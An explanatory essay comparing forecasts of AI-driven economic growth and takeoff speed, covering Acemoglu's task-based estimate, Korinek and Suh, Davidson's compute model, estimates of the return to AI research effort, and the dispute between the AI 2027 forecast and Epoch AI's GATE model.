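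In the baseline AGI scenario, the distribution is bounded and h reaches zero after 20 years, so there is no longer a ceiling. Machines can then do all the work, including building more machines, and output becomes nearly proportional to capital. With Korinek and Suh's values, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and in the long run households save 56 percent of output. Each unit of capital therefore adds 0.28 units of new capital a year while 0.10 units wear out, which gives growth of 18 percent a year.

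An aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 5 years instead of 20. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but an unbounded tail of them remains. Wages collapse and then recover after about nine years, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, and growth slows to the pace at which machines take over the remaining tasks.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the scenarios and identifies the distribution of complexity as the main difference between them. The speed of automation matters too. If machines took over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1 percent, output and wages would both grow by 18 percent a year, even with an unbounded distribution. With a bounded distribution, growth eventually reaches that rate however slowly automation proceeds, but wages collapse because workers are then paid no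 more than it would cost to use a machine instead.

People who accept this model can still disagree about the values of its parameters. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year instead of 0.5, long-run growth would be 8 percent. Korinek and Suh also show that factors the model leaves out can greatly change the result. Growth eventually stops if production needs a raw material in fixed supply, while output can approach infinity in finite time if machines also take over research. They expect both factors to matter, but leave a model that combines them to future work.

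### No inputs give 18 percent

Acemoglu's formula cannot reproduce this growth rate, even with the most extreme inputs. If AI could help with every task, were always profitable to use and made labour free within a decade, productivity would rise by labour's share of costs, which is 57 percent. That is 5.7 points a year. Multiplying by 1.5 to allow for extra investment gives about 8.6 points, and adding ordinary growth of about 2 percent brings the total to less than 11 percent a year.

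Acemoglu's formula could not reproduce the growth in Korinek and Suh's model even if it allowed larger numbers. It gives a single gain, and growth returns to its old rate once firms have adopted AI. In their model, growth continues at 18 percent a year, which multiplies output by about 5 in ten years and by 27 in twenty. After full automation, A stays constant and nearly all growth comes from additional capital, so statisticians would measure almost no growth in total factor productivity. Acemoglu could therefore forecast that quantity correctly and still miss the rapid growth in output.

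Korinek and Suh can come much closer to Acemoglu's forecast than he can to theirs, since their business-as-usual scenario has growth of about 2 percent. Even in that scenario, agreement about the share of tasks automated would not bring the two forecasts together. From their starting values, machines take over a further 3.7 percent of all tasks in ten years, a little less than Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. But those values also imply that labour costs nearly nine times as much as a machine for the same task, so automating it saves almost 90 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 27 percent saving on labour costs. Automation of every kind, including AI, produces all the growth in their model.

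The estimates differ partly because Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years, while the baseline AGI scenario takes twenty to reach full automation. He may accept a conditional version of Korinek and Suh's result, since he said in a 2026 interview, reported in Dünya's *Nobel ödüllü Daron Acemoğlu'ndan yapay zeka uyarısı*, that large productivity gains would require systems close to AGI. But he seems to reject the assumption that all tasks can be ranked on one scale of difficulty and automated in that order as computing power grows. If a task is hard because nobody can tell objectively whether the result is good, more computing power may not be enough to automate it.

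### Gains that the formula leaves out

Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study past automation, argue instead that the gain comes after a firm switches from people to machines, because machines improve faster than people. The switch itself saves nothing, because a firm makes it when the two cost the same. Across the industries they studied, machines improved faster by at least 3 percentage points a year.

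This structure can match Acemoglu's estimate for the first decade but imply more growth afterward. Suppose machines take over 4.6 percent of the economy at an even pace over ten years. By the end of the decade, machines have been doing the average automated task for five years, and its cost has fallen by about 15 percent. The gain is 4.6 percent times 15 percent, or 0.7 percent, as in Acemoglu's calculation. In the next decade, even without further automation, the same tasks add about another 1.4 percent if their share of costs stays the same, whereas in Acemoglu's formula they add nothing.

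Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, rejects the model for another reason. According to The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), he expects many of the benefits to come from the disappearance of the least productive firms. A formula that multiplies savings within tasks can't account for that effect. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post about the paper, he nonetheless considers an extra 0.71 percentage points of productivity growth plausible. Aghion and Bunel get almost the same figure from the formula he rejects.

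Research is probably the most important omission from Acemoglu's estimate for anyone interested in takeoff. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that wider use of computing in research could by itself double the rate of productivity growth, and that Acemoglu sets this possibility aside in a sentence. Aghion and Bunel also leave the effect on research out of their figures, but they acknowledge this and expect the effect to raise growth permanently, though they say they cannot tell by how much or when.

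### What the forecasters have said since

Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimate. In Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he called his numbers guesses but said the basis for them remained. In an essay from July 2026, he again expects AI to replace about 5 percent of what people do within ten years and to add about 1.5 percent to GDP, including the effect of extra investment. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* quotes him calling the 5 percent "no more than a guesstimate".

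His reason for one of the inputs does seem to have changed. In 2024 the step from 20 percent of tasks to about 5 percent came from a study of costs. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the new essay bases the same step on how slowly electricity and computers spread. This makes the number harder to dispute. Aghion and Bunel's point about falling costs was a good reply to the first argument, but it doesn't answer the second, because a firm can take decades to reorganise around a technology that is already cheap. According to the same report, Acemoglu concedes that AI models improved faster than he expected, but still thinks the forecast is broadly holding, since few applications are easy to adopt and also change how firms produce things.

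*Ignore the doomsayers*, a later newspaper article by Aghion and Bunel, repeats their 2024 estimates. Haskel and Corrado call the usual method "task accounting" and have tried another, which starts from firms' investment in software, research and other intangible assets. Their central estimate is up to 1 percentage point a year of extra growth in output per worker in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, in its notice of a 2026 talk by Haskel.

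In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas wrote that the gains from AI in individual firms and experiments were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those statistics, he wrote that he now saw signs of the gains. An extra 0.07 points a year would be far too small to notice, so if he is right, Acemoglu's inputs are probably too low. Acemoglu's formula could still be correct, since Aghion and Bunel's inputs already allow for a gain ten times as large.

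## Disagreement over values inside task-automation models

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy builds its forecast around AI's effect on research, which Acemoglu and most of his critics leave out of their figures. In Davidson's model, AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up the arrival of AI that can do more of it. Later modellers have kept this feedback loop but disagree about its strength. Plausible values for that strength can give a takeoff of a few months or a few decades.

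### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth as many calculations as those of 2020 to get the same result, each calculation in 2025 counts as ten. He assumes that some amount of computing power, perhaps a huge one, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms reduce that amount.

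The model then needs a value for the gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's takeoff starts at a fifth, when AI could already add about 10 trillion dollars a year if organisations used it wherever that was profitable, since world output is about 100 trillion dollars a year and about half of it pays for labour. His best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible because biology and past machine learning offer only weak evidence.

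How fast AI crosses the gap depends on the largest training run:

effective compute = algorithm quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expects that, without help from AI, this product would grow by about 0.7 factors of ten a year at first. Part of that growth comes from devoting a rising share of the world's AI chips to the largest run. Once the share can't rise further, the pace would fall to about 0.4. At an average of 0.5, four factors of ten would take 8 years.

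Davidson then adds a feedback loop. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks in algorithm research, chip research and the rest of the economy. Faster research brings better algorithms and cheaper chips, and higher economic output pays for larger training runs. He assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other tasks, so the loop starts early.

| Version of the model | Takeoff time |
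|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also speeds up research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with randomly drawn values | 4 years |
| The same, allowing that AI research may be much easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The random runs are typically faster than the best-guess run because some combinations of values are impossible. For example, if AGI needs only 1,000 times more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap can't be a factor of 10,000. Ruling out such cases lowers the median gap to a factor of about 2,000.

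The size of the gap strongly affects the result. Davidson attributes most of the takeoffs that last less than a year to two causes. In some, the gap is small and the largest training run still uses few of the world's chips, so a company can cross most of the gap just by spending more. In others, AI has already automated much of AI research by the time it can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks.

Davidson's own forecast is wider than his model's. Takeoff lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years in the middle 80 percent of the random runs, but he gives a range of 0.3 to 20 years, with about the same median. He widened the range by judgment, mainly because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in training and deploying AI. This widening is an informal version of the discrepancy term δ and accounts for much of his uncertainty.

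Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can enter their own inputs to Davidson's model, which the research organisation programmed for him. Users could try the more recent growth figures in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. In it, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year: 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, rounded down. At that pace, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years even if AI gave no further help, half as long as in Davidson's simple calculation. But investment can't grow 2.5 times a year indefinitely.

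### The return to research effort

Takeoff models disagree most about what happens if the supply of chips stays fixed and AI improves only its own software. Most of them describe software research with an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The proportional growth rate of A, the efficiency of AI software, is c × E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes with more effort. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. For a given effort, growth slows as A rises because ideas become harder to find, and β (beta) measures how quickly this happens.

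While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E becomes proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

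The return to research effort, r, equals λ/β and is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling cumulative research effort gives 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.8, the number of AI researchers less than doubles, and the next doubling takes longer.

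The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long if r is 1.2 and 1.15 times if r is 0.8.

| r | First three doublings | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 2.6 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

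Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. At 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

Two people who accept the same equation but use parameter values of 0.8 and 1.2 will seem to disagree fundamentally. One expects progress to explode within the decade, and the other expects it to slow down for the rest of the century. However, their forecasts are still only ten months apart after three doublings.

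### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from data from years when people did the research. If efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses figures in which both triple every year, so its r is 1.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with several others. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast inputs grew. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) relied on computer vision, Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) on chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) on both language models and computer vision. The last column shows how long ten doublings would take for each range under the previous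 table's assumptions.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 | 1.1 to 10 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 122 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 7 to 65 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 1.3 to 8 years |
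| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 1.9 to 27 years |
| Tadepalli | several measures of AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 1.5 to 95 years |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The estimate from language models is the most relevant to takeoff and has the highest central value. However, it is a single estimate from a short history, and the same researchers' figure for computer vision could be above or below 1, so it is weak evidence.

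The ranges are so wide partly because nobody knows how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures for language models that range from 2.5 times a year at the largest scale to 10 times a year, although the highest figures cover more stages of training. If research effort triples every year, a rate of 2.5 gives an r of 0.8 and a rate of 10 gives an r of 2.1.

Uncertainty about r can also leave a forecaster with a median date for an explosion but no meaningful average. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its calculations with values from Chan and colleagues, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give an r of about 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months with that r, but after almost 14 years if r is 1.04. Values just above 1 give extremely long waits, so a forecaster who can't rule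 them out faces a distribution with a very long tail. Li and colleagues show that doubling the waiting time then only halves the chance of having to wait even longer. This makes the average waiting time infinite, even if an explosion is certain to come.

### Researchers and computing power

So far, research effort has meant researchers, human or artificial, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) combine researchers and computing power in the production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, and ask what happens if the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays fixed.

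If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for the missing chips, for instance by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. Software then explodes if r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort, and software can explode only if β is negative, meaning that better algorithms make the next ones easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. So if the elasticity is below 1, whether r is 0.8, 1.2 or 3 doesn't affect whether software explodes.

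One estimate of the elasticity uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by buying far more of it per employee. For each 1 percent that labour became more expensive relative to computing power, these companies used about 2.6 percent more computing power per employee. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, so an explosion is possible.

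Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation on the assumption that research needs experiments close to the size of the best current models. If a laboratory has a hundred times as many chips but its models are also a hundred times larger, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Each experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher's time. Under this assumption, the same data give an elasticity of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

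They don't say which result is right. The calculation with raw computing power uses better data, but if it were correct, taking account of the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did. The calculation with experiments depends heavily on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed the same, but if it changed, the estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments that year as for final training runs. Because these estimates for a single year are so far apart, it is doubtful that anyone knows how the ratio changed over ten years.

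Although the elasticity is a parameter, the disagreement over it is partly structural. Someone who gets 2.58 and someone who gets −0.10 disagree about whether the input to research is chips or large experiments. More observations of the same kind would make both estimates more precise but would not show which to use.

### More tasks and cheaper tasks

Another weakness of the equation with r is that it counts researchers in units that add up, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. AI becomes more capable when it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient when it can do more work on those tasks with the same computing power.

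In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If AI only becomes more capable, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns have to be above 1.

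The return for efficiency is calculated like r, but it measures the cost of running AI instead of training it. Efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (a factor of about 2.5) and research staff at 0.86 (a factor of about 2.4), so the return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research time is spread over short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, far above the level required for an explosion.

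Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the literature. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent only the return for capability was above 1, in 7 percent only the return for efficiency was, and in 7 percent neither was. He warns that the 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges that span the published estimates, not the probability of an explosion.

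A Sobol share, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measures how much one input matters to whether an explosion happens. It is the fraction of the variance in that outcome that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's exact value.

| Input | Sobol share |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| Spread of research time over short and long tasks | 2% |
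| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of growth in the time horizon | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | about 0% |

The shares add up to 61 percent, and the rest of the variance comes from interactions between inputs. Growth of the time horizon, one of the most discussed numbers in AI forecasting, has almost no effect because the return for capability is usually well above 1. The return for efficiency is much closer to that threshold. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

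Tadepalli's central value for efficiency growth combines four estimates: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year. He gives half the weight to 1.17, the only one that measures the cost of running AI, and splits the other half equally among the rest. If all four had equal weight, efficiency would grow at 0.79 a year and the return would be 0.92 instead of 1.07. Counting computing power for experiments as a research input, along with staff, would lower the return to 0.80. Reasonable people could make either choice, and either one alone changes the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

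The outlier of 0.09, from Gundlach and colleagues, deserves more attention than its weight suggests. They retrained old kinds of models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the training run, because most of the innovations' benefit came from changes that help more in larger runs. Anyone who asks what software could achieve with a fixed supply of chips might therefore want the low figure, which gives a return of only 0.1. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies that expected ever larger training runs had little reason to look for algorithms that work well in small ones, and might find some if their supply of chips stopped growing.

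Sobol shares also depend on the model. Tadepalli includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing power their experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero is right, that omission could matter more than all six inputs in the table.

### Evidence from 2026

The condition that r must be above 1 applies once AI does all the research. To assess whether the loop could already sustain itself while people do much of the work, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the percentage by which research effort rises when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. Under full automation this percentage is 1, because the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency. It is probably lower now.

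Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, progress accelerates by itself if each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is increasing.

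This conclusion also depends on r. At 9 percent per point, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research effort by a little under 0.6 percent, so r would have to exceed about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, is just above that. If AI makes researchers only twice as productive, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, r would have to exceed about 3.5. The forecasters can therefore agree on the productivity data and still disagree about whether an explosion has begun.

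OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more useful in research. It also means that research effort is growing faster, which lowers the estimate of r unless efficiency growth speeds up to match. By mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but a day of agent running time is not necessarily worth a day of a researcher's time.

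Anthropic has tried to measure automation directly. Tadepalli describes how it divided its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time staff spend on them and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. By Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Yet the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress.

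These two findings are more compatible than they seem. Suppose AI did 26 percent of research tasks instantly and for free, and people put all their time into the other 74 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, research output would rise to at most 1/0.74², or 1.8 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from the growth model GATE, the ceiling would be 2.2 times. Real AI is neither instant nor free, so a company could hand over a quarter of its research tasks and still be far from doubling its pace. But the ceiling rises quickly with the share of tasks automated, to between 4 and 6 times the old level at half of all tasks and between 16 and 35 times at three quarters.

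The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's results on real research tasks are flat. If he is right, AI may be taking over the parts of research that are easy to check, while the rest remains as slow as before.

Cunningham and colleagues show how progress could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training an AI system involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing power that step needs, training becomes only twice as efficient. An observer who measured r during the speedup would get a high value shortly before progress slowed.

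### Experiments that would narrow r

Going by Tadepalli's ranking, the most valuable measurement is how fast AI software becomes more efficient. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the computing power used to train models after 2024, but the companies could publish the real figures. Researchers would also need to measure efficiency across several training run sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did, to learn how much of the progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips.

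Estimating the growth of research effort requires knowing how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share spent running these systems.

Measuring the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power calls for an experiment. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

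Asking what a team would produce with twice as many researchers would probably not settle much, because low and high elasticities of substitution give nearly the same output until one input has grown many times over, as the bottleneck example showed. No company can give a team ten times as many human researchers for a trial, but it may be able to give it ten times as many AI researchers.

Another trial could measure how much research speeds up as models improve. It would randomly give each researcher either a new model or an older one. If the models were five points apart on the Epoch index, the group with the new model would be about 1.5 times as productive as the other group at the current estimate of 9 percent per point, and about twice as productive at the threshold of 15 percent. A trial could detect that difference, as long as it measured completed research and not lines of code.

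Watching for acceleration would take much longer. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. Suppose r is 1.2, β is 1 and each improvement makes software 5 percent more efficient. By their formula, an observer who sees every improvement and knows how often they came at the start needs about 70 of them to keep the chance of error at 5 percent. By then, software efficiency has doubled almost five times.

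## Disagreement over structure among those who model takeoff

People who disagree about the return to research effort mostly use the same equation with different numbers. Other modellers also expect AI to automate AI research, but disagree about which equations to use. The best-documented case is the dispute over *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading AI company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within a year.

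The group published its forecasting models with the story. One predicts when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace a company's best programmers and work much faster and more cheaply. Another predicts takeoff by estimating the time from that point to superintelligence. Critics concentrated on the first model, so most of the 2025 dispute is about timelines. The dispute matters for takeoff because the group later combined the two forecasts in a single model.

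In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says the story's dates roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, though nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

### Time horizons and the shape of the trend

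The arrival model extrapolates the time horizon. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the success rates to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is its 50 percent horizon. The AI 2027 model uses the 80 percent horizon, which is shorter, and starts it at 15 minutes in 2025.

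Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) point out two problems with the measure in *AI Futures Model*, which describes their successor to the 2025 models. METR tended to use more skilled people for the longer tasks, and a model can get better at some tasks and still receive a shorter horizon because of how the curve is fitted. They think these problems make little difference in practice, but the shape of the trend matters a lot.

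Growth is exponential if each doubling of the horizon takes equally long. It is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction α (alpha) less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

time = T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

If T is 4 and α is 0.1, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Their total approaches 40 months as the number of doublings grows, so the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. With exponential growth, n doublings take n × T months.

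The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, if the first doubling takes 4 months.

| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.0 | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 16.9 | 67 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 22.8 | 91 months | 36 months |
| 1 nanosecond | 52.7 | 211 months | 40 months |

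A system with a one-nanosecond horizon can't do anything useful. But on the superexponential curve, it would take on year-long projects only about a year later than a system that starts with a one-hour horizon.

Superexponential growth also makes the required capability matter less to the forecast, so forecasters who assume it can publish similar dates even when they disagree about what AI must be able to do. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought a month and a half would be enough. With the model's first doubling of 4.5 months, that 80-fold difference shifts the forecast by 28 months if growth is exponential but only 8 months if it is superexponential.

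### titotal's critique

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal read the arrival model's code and published a long critique, mainly of the model's structure. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave the superexponential curve a probability of roughly 40 percent. With their values, the curve reaches infinity 45 months after any starting point, and the formula gives meaningless numbers after that. They drew most of their inputs at random from a range but fixed α at 10 percent, although few inputs affect the result more.

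Another reader tested this by cutting the starting horizon in the code 60-billion-fold, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date stayed in 2026, and the median moved only from 2027 to 2035. Lifland first answered, correctly, that those two medians are very different results. He then accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. He explained that the authors had chosen the curve with the present horizon in mind, and would have thought such steep growth much less likely from a lower start.

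This is a reasonable defence, but it describes a different model. Suppose the length of a doubling depends on the horizon that AI has reached, and the doubling that starts at one hour takes 4 months. Earlier doublings must then have taken longer, about 7.5 months at a horizon of one minute, and getting from one minute to 2,000 hours would take 62 months instead of 33. Starting at one minute rather than one hour would add 35 months, compared with 23 months under exponential growth, so the starting point would matter even more than on the exponential curve. The critics found insensitivity to the starting point because the simulation sets the first doubling to 4 months wherever it begins.

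titotal also rejected the reasons for expecting superexponential growth at all. The authors had suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be only half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because long projects require few extra skills. Each of those steps is about six doublings, so this does fit a 10 percent reduction. But titotal doubted the premise, since AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

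The other main reason was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the trend must eventually shoot upward. The forecasters were unsure about this. METR grades models on whether they succeed, not on whether they beat people, so even a superhuman AI could have a finite horizon if it fails more often at longer tasks. Even if the trend does turn upward eventually, it may not have started to yet.

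The disagreement could not be settled with METR's data. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points and found that they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Critics also objected that the model bends even its "exponential" curve upward, because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The modellers assumed that AI had made progress about 10 percent faster by 2025 and would speed it up much more later. When titotal ran their formula backward, it implied that progress had sped up by well over half since 2022. Jurkovic estimated AI's contribution over that period at 3 to 30 percent. Other critics thought the modellers were counting some evidence twice, because the model included both AI's help with research and superexponential growth, and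 either could explain the recent acceleration in METR's data. The modellers replied that these are separate processes and that leaving either out would also be a mistake.

Lifland and his co-authors paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors. Lifland agreed to drop one argument for the superexponential curve, which relied on companies releasing their models sooner after training and, if anything, supported the opposite conclusion. He also agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's forecast, though many people thought it did. Shortly before the critique appeared, he had posted an updated model that gave α a range and moved his median to about 2030. But the update also raised to about 90 percent the probability that growth would become superexponential at some point.

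On the central question, the authors still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and they invited critics to build something better. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median, then added that it might.

This disagreement is over structure, although by the tests proposed earlier it looks like one over a value, since a single formula contains both curves and setting α to zero turns one into the other. The data fit several values of α, so forecasters choose one based on a theory about what long tasks require. Their choice also determines which evidence is worth collecting. If METR discovered that the present horizon was one minute instead of one hour, a forecaster using the exponential curve in the table would add 23 months to the forecast, while one using the superexponential curve would add 6.

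### GATE and the route through investment

Some critics thought that assumptions of this kind determine the answer before anyone chooses a parameter value. They wanted forecasters to spend less time on ranges and more on testing basic ideas, such as whether AI can improve its own software explosively without more chips. An AI 2027 author, probably Lifland, replied that he very much sympathised with people who reject a framework for forecasting takeoff, not just its parameter values. He felt the same way, to some extent, about other people's work, such as Epoch AI's GATE model.

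He denied that his takeoff model assumed a software explosion. Many of its simulations contain none, at least one in ten fail to reach superintelligence before 2100, and a sceptic could enter values that make an explosion unlikely. This answers the charge that the model can give only one result, but a sceptic who thinks that progress depends on something other than the work of AI researchers has no way to enter that view.

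He gave no reasons for his doubts about GATE, but the two models differ in structure. Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the whole economy in three linked parts. In the first, spending on chips, data centres and research produces effective compute. In the second, the effective compute available for training and running AI determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. In the third, people, AI and other capital produce economic output, some of which pays for more AI.

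An imaginary planner decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest, to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner can't expand chip production at will, because the model adds costs for building too fast. Energy limits can also slow expansion. An optional setting makes investors uncertain how much computing power full automation will take, so they invest more cautiously and learn as they go.

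In GATE, better AI raises output, higher output raises investment, and more investment improves AI. The AI 2027 takeoff model has a shorter loop inside one company, where AI improves its own software and so becomes a better researcher. The model holds the company's computing power fixed and can still produce an intelligence explosion. GATE also includes software research, but as one of several things that investment buys.

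The difference affects conditional forecasts. If investors lost interest in AI the day after the first superhuman coder appeared, and nobody built another data centre, GATE would forecast a much slower takeoff. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast would not change, because it does not depend on new data centres.

Each model also simplifies what the other treats in detail. GATE represents all progress in algorithms as a single multiplier on computing power, without distinguishing the skills that research requires, and the tasks in its economy never change. It also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's models leave out the automation of chip design, chip factories and the wider economy.

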